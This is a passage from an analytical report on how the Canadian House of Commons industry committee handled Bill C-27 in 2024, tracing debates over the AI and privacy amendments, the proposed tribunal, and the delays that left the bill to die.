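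At least one other witness, a group that had been discussing privacy and money-laundering rules, said it was still evaluating the minister's AI proposals and would comment when the committee reached that part of the study (openparliament.ca). A different witness did not wait for the wording and called for a "reset" of AIDA even with the amendments the minister had suggested (openparliament.ca).

After the letter, witnesses could look for gaps in the amendments. Shee, the incoming co-chair of a working group at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, told members to pass the act but said it needed significant changes beyond those proposed. According to openparliament.ca, he objected that the act ignored the collection, labelling and engineering of data, which he said made up 80% of the work in AI. He wanted companies to disclose how that work was done, partly to protect the people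 doing it. The draft amendments required measures concerning training data but left the content of those measures to regulations and did not mention the workers.

The comparison involves only a few people with different specialties, so the letter cannot account for every difference between them. The comparison suggests that, without the text, the committee missed some detailed criticism of AIDA but still heard useful testimony. The complaint was stronger for privacy, where Dufresne lost his first appearance. Most of the prominent AI witnesses appeared after 28 November, when the wording was available.

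Some points were visible only in the text of the amendments. Jarvie had asked for an independent AI commissioner, and ISED's guide said the amendments would define the commissioner's role more clearly in law. But under one subsection of the draft, the minister would exercise all of the commissioner's powers if no commissioner had been designated.

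## Why the committee never reached the AI part

The committee began clause-by-clause review on 8 April 2024, more than four months after it received the text of the government's AI amendments. AIDA was in clause 39. Committees leave a bill's short title until the end, so members began with clause 2, which contained the whole privacy law. They had set aside April and May for the bill, but on 26 September they were still on clause 2.

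Members had filed 156 amendments to clause 2 alone, according to openparliament.ca. The government had 55 for the whole bill, and the Conservatives' amendments were numbered up to at least 70. By the end of May the committee had adopted about ten amendments in ten meetings. At that rate, it would have needed more than 140 additional meetings to finish the clause. The pace would probably have picked up, because the early amendments dealt with definitions that later ones relied on, but the committee was still far from reaching AIDA.

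### The number 1

The government's first amendment added the numeral "1" to a reference to the privacy law's schedule. The schedule's only effect was to keep the World Anti-Doping Agency under federal privacy rules. Schaan, the ISED official, said the Department of Justice wanted the number for clarity. Perkins asked why the only schedule in the privacy law needed a number. He concluded that the government was making room for "Schedule 2", its proposed list of high-impact AI systems, and then attacked the item on that list about moderating online content.

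Lightbound told him that the AI schedule was on page 20 of the package of amendments. Jennifer O'Connell, a Liberal, accused the Conservatives of filibustering, or talking at length to prevent a vote. "I can filibuster if you want," Perkins said, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 116* (2024). The argument lasted about 45 minutes. The amendment then passed 6 to 5, with Masse and the Conservatives voting against it.

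Perkins was right that the two schedules' numbers were connected. Schaan conceded that if members rejected "Schedule 1", the AI schedule would probably lose its number too. But the numbering had no effect on what the AI schedule would do, which members could have debated when they reached it. This exchange was probably the closest they came to debating AIDA during clause-by-clause review.

### Four meetings on "sensitive" information

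The next long debate was more useful. It was about the Conservative amendment CPC-7, Vis's proposed definition of "sensitive" information, which came up at four meetings between 29 April and 22 May. The definition mattered because a company would need a person's express consent to collect, use or disclose sensitive information.

Vis's list included all financial data. Schaan warned on 1 May that people might then have to consent every time one bank passed information to another to process a payment, and would soon tire of being asked. He cited a Supreme Court ruling that the sensitivity of financial information depends on context. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 121* (2024) shows that his colleague Samir Chhabra found smaller problems in the list. For example, it mentioned "social security" numbers, but Canadians have social insurance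 numbers.

The Bloc wanted to add a general test of whether a person would have a high expectation of privacy. Garon said that the government or the courts might not consider the list exhaustive, and that the test would allow more flexibility in interpreting the definition. The final version included the test, used the correct name for the insurance number, and kept financial data on the list.

Some of the lost time was not the committee's fault. The meeting of 1 May lasted only 43 minutes because members had to leave for a budget vote in the House, and the officials had a plane to catch afterwards.

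### The tribunal

Williams moved CPC-9 on 22 May. It removed the tribunal from the bill and let the Privacy Commissioner impose fines instead of only recommending them.

The Conservatives relied heavily on privacy commissioners. On 29 May Perkins quoted Dufresne's warning that the tribunal would add a fourth layer of review and make complaints take longer. He also quoted Therrien, the former commissioner, who had said he knew of no other jurisdiction with such a tribunal. Therrien had criticized the same design in Bill C-11 because companies would appeal instead of settling with the Commissioner, so the government knew about this objection before it introduced Bill C-27.

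Vis also raised the concern of Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, that the tribunal would complicate joint investigations with the provinces. He objected too that cabinet would appoint all of the tribunal's three to six members, only three of whom needed experience in privacy law.

Masse also wanted to remove the tribunal. He preferred to put any extra money into the Commissioner's office and let people go to court afterwards. He said he didn't believe "a black hole in the earth will open up" without a tribunal, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 126* (2024).

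Chhabra and another ISED official, Runa Angus, made the government's case over several meetings, arguing mainly that the same office should not investigate a company, judge it and fine it up to $10 million. A company could challenge such a system under the constitution, and if it won, the Commissioner might lose the new powers. Chhabra said that most comparable countries separate investigation from judgment. When Vis pressed him, he agreed that some of them separate the two within a single organization, but he thought this would be difficult in the Commissioner's office as it stood.

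The officials also argued that a tribunal would be faster. It would normally have to accept the Commissioner's findings of fact. A company could not appeal the tribunal's decision and could only ask for judicial review, in which a court checks whether the tribunal acted within its powers. A privacy case took about two years to reach the Federal Court. Angus contrasted this with the Social Security Tribunal, which had heard cases in 43 days in 2021–22, though benefits cases are probably simpler than cases involving large fines against technology companies.

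Chhabra added that the Commissioner had lost 70% of the court cases in which he was the main appellant. Those cases were only a minority of the roughly 46 Commissioner's cases that had gone to court in two decades.

The comparison with the courts also supported the government's case less than it seemed to. Angus explained that judges started afresh in privacy cases because the Commissioner could not yet make binding decisions. CPC-9 would have given the Commissioner that power, and its text, in the House of Commons minutes, provided for judicial review of his decisions, so companies would probably not have received the new hearing that the officials described. The constitutional argument was stronger, because CPC-9 did not separate the investigators from whoever set the fine.

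The Conservatives had also drafted an amendment, CPC-9, that accidentally deleted people's right to sue a company for violating their privacy. On 27 May, Perkins offered a subamendment (a change to the amendment) to restore it. His version left out the original conditions, so people would be able to sue without waiting for the Commissioner to find a violation. Schaan warned that this might create a "class-action factory", and that the courts and the Commissioner might interpret the law differently (the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 125* (2024)). Perkins thought people should not have to wait long to sue. Members had still not voted on his subamendment when they returned to the bill in September.

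### Everything else on the agenda

On 8 April the committee unanimously approved a schedule for the spring. It included extra meetings on Rio Tinto's aluminum technology and on Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), so that neither would take time from Bill C-27. The committee would turn to Bill C-352, a competition bill from the NDP leader, Jagmeet Singh, on 3 June, so the Liberals had agreed in advance to spend most of that month on work other than C-27.

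A few minutes after the committee approved the schedule, Vis moved that it immediately hold four meetings on Canada's weak productivity. He said the Bank of Canada had warned about the problem while Parliament was not sitting and that he had few other ways to respond. Garon was sure the motion was meant to delay the committee's work, and asked why members bothered to plan if they were going to contradict "what we unanimously adopted five minutes ago".

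The table lists the main business, apart from the bill itself, that came up at meetings on Bill C-27.

| Date in 2024 | Subject | Raised by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Four meetings on productivity | Vis, Conservative | Defeated 7–4 |
| 17 April | Rio Tinto | Spring schedule | Heard before the bill |
| 29 April | Subsidies for battery plants | Williams, Conservative | Defeated 6–5 |
| 27 May | Summonses to SDTC witnesses | Perkins, Conservative | Passed 6–5 |
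| 19 September | Futurpreneur | Rempel Garner, Conservative | Defeated 7–4 |
| 19 September | Credit card practices | Masse, NDP | Passed |
| 23 and 26 September | SDTC funding agreements | Perkins, Conservative | Passed 6–5 |
| 26 September | Four meetings on electric vehicles | Perkins, Conservative | Defeated 7–4 |

The opposition did not always vote together on these. Williams wanted to question the heads of Stellantis, LG Energy Solution and their joint venture NextStar about public money for their battery plant. Masse tried to add an Ontario minister to the list and lost 10 to 1. He then voted with the Liberals to defeat the motion, according to the House of Commons of Canada. He sided with the Conservatives on the SDTC summonses, mostly to be finished with the subject. He said he could see it "going in circles continuously", and he did not want to come back for it in the summer.

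Futurpreneur, a loan program for young entrepreneurs, became an issue after a news report that write-offs had cost more than $45 million. The motion called for Futurpreneur's chief executive and two ministers to testify (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2024).

The interruptions in the spring were fairly short. The productivity motion and the SDTC summonses took about 20 minutes each, and the committee sat late on 17 April, so it still spent nearly two hours on the bill. The interruptions in September were much longer. The meeting on 26 September lasted an hour and three-quarters, but members spent less than five minutes on CPC-9. Lightbound thanked Perkins for breaking the ice on the bill that session, and the officials, who had also had little to do at the previous few meetings, soon left.

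### A pause for credit cards

Masse's credit card study was at first another interruption, but it later became part of a deal. When he proposed it on 19 September, another member, apparently Garon, called the issue important but objected to adding the study on such short notice. Turnbull saw merit in the study and shared the concern about timing (openparliament.ca). The committee approved the study that day and worked out a schedule on 23 September.

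By 26 September everybody had agreed to hear from Champagne, hold four meetings on credit cards and then return to Bill C-27. Meanwhile the government would reconsider the tribunal. Masse said it had committed to come back with "more of a nuanced position", and suggested that members stop arguing about CPC-9 until it did (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 136*, 2024). Perkins didn't disagree, mentioned that there had been discussions, and used the time to move his motion on electric vehicles.

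The pause made sense at the time because members had been stuck on the same amendment since May, and Masse was already considering changes to his own amendments that might fit a new government position.

Champagne came on 3 October for a briefing on his mandate. The credit card study then ran past the four meetings planned for it, taking up 10, 24, 28 and 31 October and 7 November. At the last of these, the Conservative Jeremy Patzer moved to order documents about card fees from the departments involved, and members were still debating his motion when the meeting ended, according to the House of Commons minutes. On 21 November the committee had a proposal before it for at least two meetings on industrial carbon pricing.

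Bill C-27 was still with the committee on 10 December, when Masse asked the House to let members split it. The bill died when the session ended on 6 January 2025.

### Who held it up?

The committee met 37 times between 8 April and 12 December 2024, according to openparliament.ca's *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024*. Bill C-27 appears to have been on the agenda at 13 of the 30 meetings held up to 7 November, ten in the spring and three in September. At least seven of those 13 meetings also dealt with other business, which took up nearly all the time in September. The committee held seven more meetings from 21 November, but the bill remained in committee.

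Turnbull and Lamoureux blamed the Conservatives. The table offers plenty of support for this, since Conservatives raised six of the eight items, and so does the argument over the number 1. Garon's complaint in April is also some evidence, because he had no stake in defending the government and disagreed with parts of the bill. But short interruptions cannot explain why ten spring meetings produced so few amendments, since members spent most of that time debating clause 2.

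Perkins blamed the Liberals. On 26 September he moved a motion accusing them of filibustering five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to stop amendments the Privacy Commissioner had recommended. The best evidence for his charge is the meeting of 29 May. Masse announced at about five o'clock that he would vote against the tribunal, so the Conservatives needed only Garon's vote for a majority. Four Liberals then questioned the officials for about 85 of the remaining 90 minutes, with much repetition. Vance Badawey, who was new to the committee, repeatedly asked whether a tribunal would be fairer than a court. "I do want to be repetitive, and I do not apologize for that," he said. Chandra Arya was still speaking when time ran out.

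The Liberals may have hoped to change Masse's mind, but they had an obvious reason to avoid a vote they were likely to lose. Five meetings still seems too many, because the debate on "sensitive" information produced a definition that every party supported. Perkins had also caused a delay himself on 27 May, when he introduced a complicated change without notice and the committee had to stop while members read it.

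He also blamed the bill and the government's handling of it, saying in the same motion that the government had left it waiting for a year before second reading. The House was already debating it in November 2022, five months after its introduction, although the vote did not come until the following April. The government's 55 amendments suggest that the bill was badly prepared, but they don't explain the deadlock over the tribunal, where the government was defending part of its original design.

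Perkins withdrew the motion after a debate, and members agreed instead that Lightbound should write to Champagne about an article in *La Presse*, a Montreal newspaper. Champagne had accused the opposition of slowing the bill down. The letter would urge him "to be more cautious in his public communications" about the committee's work, according to the House of Commons of Canada. The minutes record no Liberal vote against sending it.
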